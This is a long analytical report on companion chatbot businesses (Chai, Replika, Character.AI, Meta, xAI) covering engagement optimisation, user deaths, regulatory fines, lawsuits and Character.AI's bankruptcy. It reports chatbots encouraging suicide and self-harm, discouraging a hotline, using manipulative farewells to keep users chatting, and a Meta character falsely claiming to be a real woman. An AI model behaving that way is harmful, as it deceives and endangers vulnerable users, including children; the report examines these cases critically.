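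Chai ran A/B tests of its chatbot with and without a reward model. A reward model trained on 12 million labelled replies to predict whether the user would write back made conversations 51% longer. Irvine and colleagues report a gain of up to 70% in their abstract, but the largest gain in their results is 54%. They attribute about 37 percentage points of that 54% to the reward model, and part of it came from switching to a better chatbot.

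They also followed new users for 30 days, with at least 10,000 people in each group.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user writes back | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10% of new users would otherwise have been chatting on day 30, a 30.3% increase would raise the figure to 13%.

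Retention improved least with the reward model that lengthened conversations most. The difference between 12.1% and 24.7% is only about twice what chance would typically produce, so the experiment needs repeating. But the result fits Kleinberg and colleagues' model of the impulsive and considered selves, and it gives a company that sells subscriptions a reason to avoid the crudest engagement target. Chai did not report any measure of harm.

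Chai also artificially delayed the chatbot's replies. One extra second shortened conversations by 3%, and two seconds shortened them by 6%. A safety check that added a second to each reply would therefore reduce engagement even if it never blocked anything.

Training the reward model on ten times as many labelled replies added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while giving it ten times as many parameters added 5. An app with more users collects more labels, which improve its reward model and lengthen conversations, and longer conversations supply more labels. Irvine and colleagues planned to exploit this loop by repeatedly retraining both the chatbot and the reward model on the latest conversations.

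### The death of a Belgian user

In 2023, Belgian newspapers reported that a man in his thirties with a young family had killed himself after six weeks of conversations with a Chai character called Eliza. His widow said, "Without these conversations with the chatbot, my husband would still be here", according to The Brussels Times' *Belgian man dies by suicide following exchanges with ChatGPT* (2023), whose headline names the wrong product. Her view carries weight because she saw his last weeks, but nobody can know what he would have done without the app. Journalists also tried the same technology for De Standaard's *Chatbot encourages Belgian to commit suicide* (2023) and found that it could encourage suicide.

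After the death became public, Chai added a feature that showed helpful text under messages about unsafe topics. The company compared it to the notices on Twitter and Instagram. It also sent Motherboard, Vice's technology site, a picture of a character answering a question about suicide by giving a hotline. Vice's tests soon found that problems remained, according to Futurism's *Appalling Tragedy*.

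Thomas Rialan, a co-founder of Chai and a co-author of the paper, told Motherboard that it would be wrong to blame the developers of GPT-J and that "all the optimisation towards being more emotional, fun and engaging" was Chai's work. He openly admitted Chai's role in how the chatbot came to behave, but this isn't evidence that Chai had earlier rejected a suicide warning to protect usage. However, the company's own comparison shows that social networks already had such warnings, so Chai could have had one from the start.

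### Replika's business and the Italian order

Replika, made by the San Francisco company Luka, gives each user a companion who can be a friend, a mentor, a partner or a spouse. Reuters reported that Replika had 2 million users, 250,000 of whom paid (Tong, 2023, *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?*). For $69.99 a year, a user could make the companion a romantic partner. If every paying user was on that plan, Replika earned about $17.5 million a year. Roughly half of its users were in a romantic relationship with their companion, according to *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024).

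Artem Rodichev, Replika's former head of AI, who had worked there for seven years, told Tong that the company put more emphasis on sexual content once it realised this could increase subscriptions. He was running another chatbot company when he said this. Eugenia Kuyda, Replika's founder and chief executive, denied that the company had lured users with promises of sex, but confirmed that it had briefly advertised "NSFW" (not suitable for work) pictures during an experiment with sending users "hot selfies".

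Some users received unwanted sexual messages. Vice reported that companions had gone from helpful to "unbearably sexually aggressive", as Business Insider (2023) put it. On 2 February 2023 Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante privacy, ordered Luka to stop processing the personal data of users in Italy. Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023) gives the reasons. Replika asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender, did not block people who said they were children, and gave them wholly unsuitable replies. The regulator also thought that an app meant to improve mood could increase the risks to emotionally fragile users. The order did not require Luka to remove erotic role-play for adults.

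### The removal of erotic role-play and its partial return

In early February, Replika's companions started changing the subject when users tried erotic role-play. Luka did not officially announce the change, according to PC Gamer's *A chatbot with roots in a dead artist's memorial*. Travis Butterworth, who considered himself married to his companion, Lily Rose, told Tong that she had become "a shell of her former self". Another user said it felt as if the company had "lobotomized" his Replika. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* treats the removal as a natural experiment on how people respond to such a loss. It proposes that users perceived a break in the companion's identity, as if someone they knew had gone.

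Kuyda told Tong that the removal had nothing to do with the Italian order or investor pressure, and that she wanted to set safety and ethical standards. But many large venture-capital funds avoid anything close to pornography, so Luka had a commercial reason to remove the content even though the content sold subscriptions.

On 24 March, Luka let only users who had signed up before 1 February switch back to the earlier version. According to Inquirer's *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users* (2023), Kuyda wrote that the only way to make up for these users' loss was to "give them their partners back exactly the way they were". Kuyda said that Replika would not support erotic content in future, according to Business Insider, although Butterworth found Lily Rose sexual again as soon as he switched her back.

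Luka limited erotic role-play to existing users, although offering it to new customers too could have brought in more subscriptions. The limit fits Kuyda's explanation, since existing users were the ones who had lost a relationship. Their anger could also cost Luka subscriptions, so the decision helped protect revenue as well. A day after the announcement, Kuyda said that a "low single-digit percent" of eligible users had switched back. That was too soon to show how many wanted to, because some would not yet have heard about the option.

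Luka had told customers it was restoring a feature, but it described the same policy to the Italian regulator as a restriction. On 31 March, a week after the restoration, it asked the regulator to lift the order and listed the steps it had taken. According to Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), one step was restricting sexual conversations to users active on 1 February. Listing that step to the regulator seems inconsistent with Kuyda's statement that the removal had nothing to do with Italy, but a firm that wants a ban lifted will mention every change that might help, whatever its original reason.

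The restriction left an obvious gap in protection for children, because the users who got erotic role-play back had all joined before Luka strengthened its age checks. Any children among them may never have had their age checked. Luka told the regulator that its mobile app already had an age gate and that all adult content was behind a paywall, but the regulator found no age verification as of 2 February 2023. A paywall would have kept out many children, but not those who could use a parent's card.

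Restoring the old version weakened a safeguard, but removing that version had also harmed adults who had formed attachments with the company's encouragement. Age checks and a setting to refuse sexual messages would have addressed the Italian complaints without changing every companion. A gradual change with notice would also have been kinder. Replika now limits explicit romantic content and warns users about emotional dependence, according to Desde Abajo's *Mi novia es una IA y me ha dejado* (2026), though forum comments indicate that users still fall in love with their companions.

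### The fine

In June 2023, the regulator agreed to suspend its order if Luka met several conditions, including an age gate and a waiting period to stop children who were turned away from immediately entering a new date of birth. Luka promised to block sexual conversations for users in Italy and limit romantic ones to paying users. It argued that a payment card would serve as an extra age check. Unusually for a safeguard, the payment requirement also helped sell subscriptions.

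The regulator, Garante privacy, decided in April 2025 that Luka had broken data-protection law. As of February 2023, the company had no age checks, no clear legal basis for its use of personal data and an inadequate privacy policy. Luka later added age checks, but the regulator found that they were still easy to defeat. A child the app had turned away could open a private browser window and register with another email address. Someone who had joined with a false date of birth could later enter the real one and keep using the app.

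Garante privacy's *AI* (2025) announced a €5 million fine against Luka and a new investigation into how the company trained its model. Luka challenged the fine in court. The fine equals about a third of the $17.5 million that Replika's subscribers might have paid in 2023. Relative to revenue, it is far larger than the payments in Meta's settlement with the US states.

This is strong evidence that Replika lacked a basic safeguard, since a regulator examined the app and Luka did not contest the age-check findings during the proceedings. The regulator did not examine why Luka had no age check. An age check adds a step for every new user, so it might have reduced sign-ups, but the decision cites no forecast or message in which Luka gave that reason.

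### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot before they close the app. De Freitas and colleagues found a farewell in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of those with two newer companions. More than half of the longest conversations included one. A goodbye is therefore a signal to the app that a user, often a heavily engaged one, is about to leave.

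To see what companion apps do with this information, the researchers audited six popular ones. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four messages with a companion before sending a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 responses from each app, and two coders sorted the manipulative ones into six types:

- suggesting that the user is leaving too soon;
- hinting at something the user will miss;
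- implying that the companion will suffer;
- pressing the user to answer a question;
- ignoring the goodbye;
- using language of physical restraint, such as grabbing the user's arm.

| App | Manipulative responses |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average across the first five apps was 37.4%, the study's main figure. Including Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, lowers the average to 31%. The coders agreed almost perfectly, but they also wrote the study, and their definition of manipulation was broad enough to include "You're leaving already?", which a friend might say without manipulating anyone.

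The audit recorded only what the companions wrote, so it can't show why they wrote it. A possessive goodbye could come from engagement training, from the character's instructions, or from fiction in the training data. Chai had the lowest rate of the five commercial apps two years after it published its method for training on engagement. It may have changed its models in the meantime, but the result is a reason not to assume that an engagement target must produce clingy goodbyes. Flourish shows that a companion can do without them. It had no ads or paid extras, but it was the only such app in the audit, so its business model may not be the reason.

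### What manipulative goodbyes do to users

In an experiment with 1,161 adults, De Freitas and colleagues tested whether these messages work. Participants talked for 15 minutes to a chatbot named Jessie, then said goodbye. Jessie replied with a polite farewell or one of five manipulative messages taken from the audit. Participants could leave at once or chat for up to ten more minutes. A separate group of 1,137 adults read one of these exchanges on a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

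| Jessie's reply | Time after the goodbye | Messages after the goodbye | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite or neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hints at one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 48 |
| Says it exists only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 70 |

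All five messages kept people talking longer. The study's headline figure, an increase of up to 14 times, is relative to a very low baseline. Even the most effective message added less than a minute and a half on average.

The researchers also asked participants how Jessie's reply made them feel. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages after each of the five manipulative replies, but not why they stayed longer. They often wrote to tell the chatbot off. Curiosity explained the extra time and messages when Jessie hinted that it had more to say. Enjoyment and guilt explained neither. Of 250 people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, 75% repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it.

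Participants' feelings were not assigned at random, so the evidence for why the messages worked is weaker than the evidence that they worked. Another experiment supports the curiosity explanation. Among people who had chatted for 15 minutes, the hint raised curiosity from 52 to 68 on a 100-point scale and left enjoyment unchanged at about 57. The hint worked just as well after five minutes of conversation, so its effect doesn't depend on a long relationship.

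The forceful messages could drive customers away. People who read them were more inclined to quit the app, to warn others, and to think the company deserved to be sued. The hint had the largest effect on use and no detectable effect on any of these risks. A company that watched for complaints would probably drop the forceful messages and keep the hint, just as it would probably keep the mild sign-up page in Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiment.

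These results concern the minutes after a goodbye. The study did not measure whether people came back the next day, and the people who reported an intention to quit were only imagining that they used the app. The neutral farewell they read was also rather curt ("Okay. That's all for now"), which may have hidden a small dislike of the hint.

### The evidence on loneliness

The best argument for companion apps is that they can make people less lonely. De Freitas and colleagues cite their own earlier research, which found that talking to an AI companion reduces loneliness, largely because users feel heard. In one dataset from that research, 314 people talked to a companion based on GPT-4 for 15 minutes a day over a week. The lead researcher has reported both a benefit and a harm from companion apps, so a general bias against them is less likely.

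A week of short, fixed sessions is weak evidence about someone who spends hours a day with a companion for three years. The researchers also had no subscription to sell and no need to stop people from leaving their chatbot. Commercial companions might relieve loneliness just as well, or they might displace friends and family over time. A randomized trial lasting months that measured both loneliness and time spent with other people could help distinguish these possibilities.

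Users' accounts are evidence of the benefit, but also of the harm that came with it. Andrew McCarroll, who said that the update had lobotomised his companion, had started using Replika with his wife's blessing while she was ill. Such grief is good evidence of attachment, which comforted some users but also gave Luka power over them, because the company could change their companions overnight. While looking for an explanation on internet forums, Butterworth met a woman in California who had also lost her Replika, and the two began texting each other.

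## Character.AI: from teenage users to bankruptcy

On Character.AI, people chat with characters such as cartoon heroes, celebrities and imaginary partners, many of them created by other users. The company behind it, Character Technologies, let teenagers hold open-ended conversations with these characters for three years, until November 2025. It filed for bankruptcy eleven months later. Despite the timing, the company's finances suggest that it failed for a reason other than protecting children.

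### The founders leave Google

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas were principal engineers on LaMDA, a Google language model built for open-ended conversation. Google's executives kept LaMDA from the public because they still had doubts about its safety, ethics and moderation, according to *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2026), the Kentucky Attorney General's consumer-protection suit against both men and their company, Character Technologies. The two men founded the company in 2021 and released Character.AI on 16 September 2022.

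In an April 2023 interview quoted in the complaint, Shazeer said large companies worry about launching products that can say anything, and weigh the risk against the possible gain. He said a startup could "just move faster" and that he wanted to "launch as fast as we can". These remarks are good evidence that he valued speed, though he was not talking about children or any particular safeguard. His account also shows how one firm's caution can fail to protect the public. Google had a reputation to lose and held its chatbot back, and two of its engineers left to launch a similar one.

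Kentucky argues that the founders already knew the dangers. Its complaint says that Google decided against a release after its engineer Blake Lemoine said publicly in June 2022 that LaMDA was sentient, and that the founders then left. But the same complaint says they founded their company in 2021, which contradicts that sequence. They could still have learned of the controversy before they launched Character.AI in September 2022.

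Kentucky also claims that the founders knew their product wasn't ready, because they had not finished safety work described in a February 2022 paper on LaMDA. Research papers often list unfinished work, so this is weak evidence of what they believed about a different product.

### Growth among teenagers

In 2023 investors led by the venture-capital firm a16z put $150 million into Character.AI, valuing it at $1 billion. The company had more than 20 million monthly users, according to a third-party statistics site cited in Kentucky's complaint. Pennsylvania's complaint puts the number of characters created by users at over 18 million.

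Harrison Dupré (2026) recounts in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* that the app was popular with children from its earliest days, and that the company said it was safe for anyone aged 13 or over. Apple's store rated it 12+ in 2023, according to Doe (2025), a mother who told a US Senate committee that her autistic son had developed panic attacks and begun harming himself within months of downloading it. The timing she describes does not by itself show that the app caused these changes.

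Until late 2025, the app accepted whatever date of birth a user typed in, according to Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026). This was a poor way to keep children out, but it gave the company a record of every child who entered a true date. State attorneys general now say that 2.1 million of Character.AI's 21 million American accounts, or 10%, belong to minors. Counting teenagers who claimed to be adults would raise that share.

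Kentucky says the characters "were designed to entice children" and gives examples from *Paw Patrol*, *Bluey* and *Sesame Street*. Users as well as the company made characters, so the presence of these examples is better evidence that Character.AI tolerated them than that it designed them for children. Even so, the company should have expected characters from children's shows to attract young users.

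### Sewell Setzer's death and his mother's lawsuit

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, killed himself in 2024 after months of intimate conversations with Character.AI's chatbots. On 22 October that year his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google for wrongful death. Her complaint, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2024), alleges that AI developers intentionally make their systems seem human in order to blur fiction and reality.

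The defendants replied that the First Amendment barred all of Garcia's claims and that the app was not a product under product-liability law. Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, describes Judge Anne Conway's May 2025 ruling on these arguments. Conway said she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She also held that the app was a product for claims about defects in the app, such as the alleged lack of age verification and reporting tools, but not for claims about ideas expressed in the chats. Under that approach, a company could be liable for a missing safeguard whether or not its chatbot's output counts as speech. Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed but did not decide whether they were true.

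No court will now decide that in Garcia's case, because the parties told the court on 7 January 2026 that they had agreed to settle, and in October they ended the case for good. The terms of the settlement are not on the court's docket. Three other lawsuits by families ended in settlements, including *A.F. v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2024), which two parents brought in Texas on behalf of their children. Moen found that no court had held any chatbot company liable for a death or injury.

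The settlements also kept much of the evidence private. Garcia (2025) told the Senate committee that her lawyers had read what her son wrote in the minutes before his death, but that she could not see it herself because the company claimed the messages as trade secrets. The school districts' case against Meta produced hundreds of internal exhibits, but the families' cases against Character.AI ended before anything comparable became public, so there is much less evidence of what Character.AI's managers knew or why they acted.

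### From crisis messages to a ban on open-ended chat

After Garcia sued, Character.AI added a pop-up with a link to a suicide hotline, a notice after an hour of chatting and, in December 2024, a separate model for teenagers. From 2025, teenagers could also have the app send a parent a weekly summary of their use, but not the text of their chats.

Some of the early protections did not work. Shortly after the suit, Harrison Dupré and colleagues at Futurism found many characters devoted to suicide. These characters were often described as experts in suicide prevention, but they romanticised suicide in conversation. One responded as if offended when the reporters said they wanted human help, and discouraged them from contacting a hotline.

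On 29 October 2025 the company announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 from 24 November. This was a far stronger safeguard than an hourly notice because it removed the app's main feature for these users. The ban came 13 months after Garcia's suit and more than three years after launch.

Minors could still use other features, including Stories, which lets them set up scenarios between characters. Kentucky alleges that Stories depicts violence and explicit relationships. The state also says children could get back into open-ended chats by entering a false date of birth, although the company said it had introduced age checks.

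Character.AI therefore delayed a safeguard, but the public evidence doesn't establish that it did so to protect usage. No one has published a company forecast of lost users, or a manager's message giving that loss as a reason to wait. The company might also have hoped that milder measures would be enough. When it acted, it gave up teenagers' chats only a few months after it began selling ads in the app.

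### What Kentucky's complaint establishes

Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character.AI on 8 January 2026, the day after Garcia's settlement became public. He says thousands of Kentuckians under 18 actively use the app (Route Fifty, *Kentucky attorney general’s lawsuit says AI company ‘preys’ on youth*, 2026). The state asks for $2,000 for each wilful violation of its consumer-protection law, the company's profits from the alleged practices, and a permanent ban on those practices in Kentucky.

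The first public version of the complaint had many passages blacked out. On 7 October Coleman filed an unredacted version, and Horwitz (2026) reported on its contents for Reuters in *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*.

The strongest evidence of what Character.AI knew is a March 2025 email to its help centre, in which a user reported that a chatbot had turned aggressive, mocked the user as a mentally ill child and urged suicide. If the email is genuine, the company had notice of that kind of failure eight months before it ended open-ended chats for minors. The email doesn't show who at the company read it or what they did about it.

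The complaint also quotes chats from 2025. In one, a chatbot insulted a user unhappy with their appearance and recommended starvation. In another, a chatbot encouraged someone considering self-harm. Horwitz notes that the circumstances of these chats are unclear. The state does not give the ages of everyone involved, though it alleges that at least some were children. It matters whether the messages came from a distressed teenager, an investigator trying to provoke a bad reply, or an adult who had set up a cruel character on purpose.

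If the transcripts are accurate, the app's filters failed in those conversations, whichever of these explanations is right. A few examples can't establish how often that happened among 20 million monthly users. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, tried to reproduce the behaviour but could not. That is only slight evidence of improvement, because one journalist's short test would probably miss a rare failure.

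In its own description of the company, Kentucky says that Character.AI lacked parental controls and adequate content filtering, put engagement before children's well-being, and "deliberately prioritized blitzscaling", meaning very fast growth at the expense of efficiency. The chats give some support to the claim about filtering. Supporting the claim about engagement would require evidence such as a usage target or an A/B test result, and Horwitz quotes neither. He reports nothing from Kentucky's filing nearly as strong as the evidence on Chai, which published the engagement-trained reward model it used, or on Meta, whose growth team wrote down how many teenagers the company would lose with a private default.

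The founders' statements about speed fit Kentucky's account, but a company can rush out a product without rejecting any safeguard because of its effect on usage. No court has ruled on the state's claims.

### The company's finances

On 12 October 2026, Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in the US, which lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its reorganisation or sale. In its announcement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". AiSeek's *Character.AI Enters Bankruptcy Sale Process* (2026) reports that the company estimated its assets and liabilities at between $50 million and $100 million each.

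Colin Adams, the chief executive, described the finances in a declaration to the court. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) gives the main figures, as reported by the technology site 404 Media. The amounts for 2026 are monthly averages calculated from eight-month totals.

| Item | Amount per month |
|---|---|
| Computing, 2024 | $13.8 million |
| Computing, 2025 | $10 million |
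| Computing, January–August 2026 | $7.0 million |
| Salaries and benefits, January–August 2026 | $2.5 million |
| Subscription revenue in the best month | $2.8 million |
| Revenue from all sources in the best month | $5.3 million |
| Loss as of August 2026 | $8–9 million |

In each of these periods, the company's monthly computing bill alone exceeded its highest monthly revenue. With 20 million monthly users, the 2025 bill was about 50 cents per user each month, while peak revenue was about 27 cents. Adams wrote that the company had struggled with profitability "at all times", which includes the years when teenagers could chat freely.

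In 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and rehired both founders. That sum would have covered 16 years of computing at the 2024 rate, but much of it reportedly went to buying out shareholders. The company then tried to close the gap by introducing ads in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026, moving to cheaper computing, and adapting freely available foundation models instead of developing its own. It also cut staff, and many other employees quit because they doubted it would survive.

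### Did the restriction on minors ruin the company?

The published figures don't separate revenue before and after November 2025, so the cost of the restriction has to be estimated. If minors supplied 10% of revenue, in line with their share of American accounts, losing all of it would have cost about $530,000 a month at the company's peak. If they supplied half, the loss would have been $2.65 million a month, still less than a third of what the company was losing each month in August 2026.

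The restriction also saved money, because the company paid for computing whenever a teenager sent a message. If minors accounted for 10% of computing in 2025, serving them cost about $1 million a month, nearly twice the estimated revenue from them, so ending their chats would have reduced the company's losses. Many teenagers don't have a payment card, so they may well have been less profitable than the average adult.

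The saving would have been smaller if teenagers moved to Stories, or if the company had already paid for computing capacity it could no longer use. Losing a young audience may also have put off investors, on whom an unprofitable startup depends, and adults may have left because teenagers no longer took part in the community. These effects could have hastened the bankruptcy, but none explains why the company was spending $13.8 million a month on computing before the restriction.

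Litigation is a more plausible cause of the bankruptcy than the restriction, and the company says legal costs contributed. But Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that the company itself called its business unsustainable even without its legal problems. The figures in the table support this. Even if the company had paid no lawyers and had matched its best month's revenue every month in 2026, computing and staff costs alone would have left it losing more than $4 million a month.

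Regulation is hard to separate from litigation because several states began investigating after Garcia sued. Both also resulted partly from the missing safeguards. With an earlier age check, the company might have lost some sign-ups, but it could have avoided some of these lawsuits and investigations. If child safety contributed to the bankruptcy, acting too late probably did more damage than the restriction itself.

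### Why the states feared a buyer would undo the safeguards

Two days after the bankruptcy filing, 40 attorneys general sent the court a notice about any sale. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) explains their concern that the restrictions on minors were incomplete and "not compulsory", and that a buyer could reverse them.

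The company had voluntarily banned open-ended chats for minors. The families' lawsuits had ended without a court ordering the ban, and Kentucky's request for a permanent injunction was still undecided. A new owner could therefore drop the ban at its own discretion, except where one of the newer state laws on companion chatbots required it.

A buyer would also take on a business that loses millions of dollars a month, so it would have to raise revenue or cut costs quickly. Letting teenagers back in could increase usage, but it would make financial sense only if the new owner earned more from their chats than it spent on computing. Character.AI may never have managed that, though a buyer with cheaper models or better advertising might. The new owner could also save money by employing fewer moderators, which would weaken protections for adults as well.

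The states also worried about privacy, because the assets for sale included records of users' conversations with the chatbots about their mental health, relationships and emotional struggles. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a draft sale contract omitted all nine conditions the states had set. In November, 42 attorneys general moved to block the sale.

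### The auction

Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC made the first bid for the app and its user data, offering $10 million. The company had been created the day before Character.AI selected it. Character.AI tried to keep the owner's identity secret, but the judge insisted on disclosure, and the backer turned out to be the New York investment firm Octave Advisors (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*).

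Smirks and Pangs won the auction in early December with a bid that included $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Character.AI's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), values the whole bid at over $32 million. Disney, which had demanded a year earlier that Character.AI remove Disney characters, will pay another $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property. Together, the two bids equal about 5% of Character.AI's 2023 valuation.

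Disney has also said it will hire most of Character.AI's workforce, so the app's new owner may have to run the filters and age checks without many of the people who built them.

The company says it will not transfer the accounts or data of users under 18 to the buyer. This answers part of the states' objection about privacy, but the accounts of teenagers who registered as adults will presumably be transferred. If 30% to 40% of teenage users did so, as Meta found among its own, the 2.1 million known minors would imply another 0.9 to 1.4 million, less any that the newer age checks have caught. The exclusion also doesn't stop the buyer from admitting new teenagers next year.

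Character.AI says that Smirks and Pangs is "committed to maintaining" its safety and privacy standards. That commitment, made in a press release, is about as easy to reverse as the voluntary policy that worried the states. The court will consider the sale on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete it around the end of the month. If the deal falls through, a backup bidder, Immersive Holdings, can buy the app. The states could get a rule that binds either buyer if the judge makes protections for minors a condition of the sale.

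## Meta's AI characters and xAI's Grok

Teenagers had to find and download Character.AI, but Meta and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, put similar characters into apps that already had huge audiences. Adam Billen of the advocacy group Encode AI draws this contrast in Hendrix's *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta's AI Chatbot Policies* (2025), and he expects most young people to encounter such chatbots whether they want to or not. At both companies, insiders have told reporters that the chief executive wanted chatbots with fewer restrictions.

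### Zuckerberg's complaint and Meta's written rules

Meta offers a general assistant, Meta AI, and characters with their own personalities on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. According to two people cited by Jeff Horwitz of Reuters, Mark Zuckerberg criticized the managers of these products in 2024 for moving too cautiously on digital companions and complained that safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring. Meta did not comment on this account, which Common Dreams quotes from Horwitz's reporting.

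The two people were recalling meetings and did not give their names. "Boring" is also ambiguous. It could describe a chatbot that refuses to help with a murder mystery, which a manager could fix without changing anything for children.

Meta's rules for its chatbots are firmer evidence, because Meta confirmed that the document Horwitz obtained was genuine. The document, titled "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", was more than 200 pages long. According to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, which carries the Reuters report, it defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when they built and trained the chatbots. According to the document, an acceptable reply was not necessarily one that Meta wanted. But a contractor who followed the standards would not mark an acceptable reply as a fault, so the training would not discourage it.

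These standards allowed a chatbot to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child and praise a child's appearance in intimate terms. One example involved an eight-year-old. The standards prohibited the chatbot from describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable and, according to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*, from describing sexual acts to a child during role-play. Meta doesn't allow children under 13 on its platforms, yet its staff had written rules for talking to them. *Letter to Meta on AI chatbots*, from Senator Markey's office, also points this out.

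Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, approved the 200 pages of standards. Some of them may not have read the passages about children, but someone had considered children specifically, because the limits depended on age. The legal and policy teams had recommended the safeguard in the dispute over private Instagram accounts, against the growth team's opposition, but approved the permissive version of the chatbot rules.

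The standards were strict elsewhere, barring definitive medical or legal advice and requiring staff to reject requests for nude pictures of Taylor Swift. For one such request, the suggested alternative was a picture of her holding an enormous fish. Meta's staff could evidently write a refusal that wasn't boring, so addressing Zuckerberg's complaint did not require weaker limits for children.

### The disclosure and Meta's answers

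Reuters published its report on 14 August 2025. Meta had already removed the passages that allowed chatbots to flirt and engage in romantic role-play with children, after receiving questions from Reuters earlier that month. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said these examples were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which prohibited sexualised role-play between adults and minors. He acknowledged that Meta had enforced those policies inconsistently. Meta had left in place other passages that Reuters had questioned, including one that let a chatbot argue on request that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Meta declined to show Reuters the new version.

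A Meta representative also described the passages as hypotheticals, not actual policy, according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*. This is a weak defence, because a contractor deciding whether a reply is acceptable will treat the guide's examples as policy.

Meta had also received earlier warnings. In April 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta's chatbots would take part in sexual fantasies with minors, and the advocacy group ParentsTogether Action warned about the chatbots the same month. In a test that year, staff posed as a 14-year-old, and Meta AI encouraged the fictional teenager to pursue a relationship with an adult. The sexual role-play the *Journal* found went beyond what the written standards allowed, so stricter wording alone would not have prevented it.

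The missing safeguards also affected adults. Horwitz reported on Thongbue Wongbandue, a man with a cognitive impairment who died after being injured on his way to meet a Meta chatbot called "Big sis Billie". The chatbot had insisted that it was a real woman and given him an address. Livia Garofalo, a researcher quoted by Hendrix, notes that Meta's rules did not explicitly restrict either behaviour. She argues that regularly reminding users that a character is artificial would conflict with a company's interest in engagement. That is plausible, but she cites no test of how much the reminders would reduce engagement.

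The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens* (2025) reports that, after the disclosure, Meta changed its chatbots to block conversations with teenagers about self-harm and romance. In October it announced new tools for parents, and in January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to AI characters until an updated version was ready.

### The messages about parental controls

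A few days after that suspension, Reuters reported on internal messages that New Mexico's attorney general had obtained for the child-safety case, which the state later won. In one, an employee told a colleague that "we" had "pushed hard for parental controls to turn GenAI off", but that generative AI leaders had pushed back, "stating Mark decision". According to the filing that quoted these messages, Zuckerberg did oppose "explicit" conversations between chatbots and minors. Meta accused the state of "cherry picking documents".

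The message is good evidence that staff proposed parental controls and met resistance, but weaker evidence about Zuckerberg, because the writer was passing on what other managers had said about his decision. It also includes no reason for the decision, whereas Anna Stepanov's memo about Facebook's ranking was first-hand and recorded his reason.

Lost usage isn't an obvious reason either. Instagram's optional tools had adoption rates below 1%, and if few parents had used an off switch, Meta would have lost few teenage users. Parents might have been keener to switch off a chatbot than teenagers were to limit themselves, and a forecast from Meta's growth team would help settle this. In January, the month before New Mexico's trial was due to start, Meta stopped all teenagers from talking to its AI characters, at least for a time, which must have reduced usage more than the switch would have.

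### Grok's companions

xAI launched its chatbot, Grok, in November 2023 and promised that it would answer "spicy" questions that other AI systems rejected. Musk had accused OpenAI of building "woke AI" and promoted Grok as an unfiltered alternative, as Fortune (2025) describes. This was at first mainly a promise about opinions and jokes. In 2025 xAI extended it to sex.

The fullest account of that change is *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a February 2026 *Washington Post* investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, who interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI and obtained internal documents. xAI had told several teams to skip sexual and disturbing material so that Grok would not learn to produce it. In spring 2025 it asked the staff who shaped Grok's replies to sign a waiver accepting that they would work with such material. By summer it had relaxed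 the earlier rule, and one worker heard that it was fine to label AI-generated nudes.

Other reporting supports this account. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire as Grok chatbot flagged* (2025) summarises *Business Insider*'s interviews with more than 30 current and former workers. Twelve of them had come across large amounts of explicit material, including users' requests for AI-generated child sexual abuse images.

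Two people told Siddiqui and colleagues that Musk repeatedly used meetings to champion a new engagement metric called "user active seconds," which measured how long people spent talking to Grok. A chatbot can raise this number by being useful or by making conversations harder to leave.

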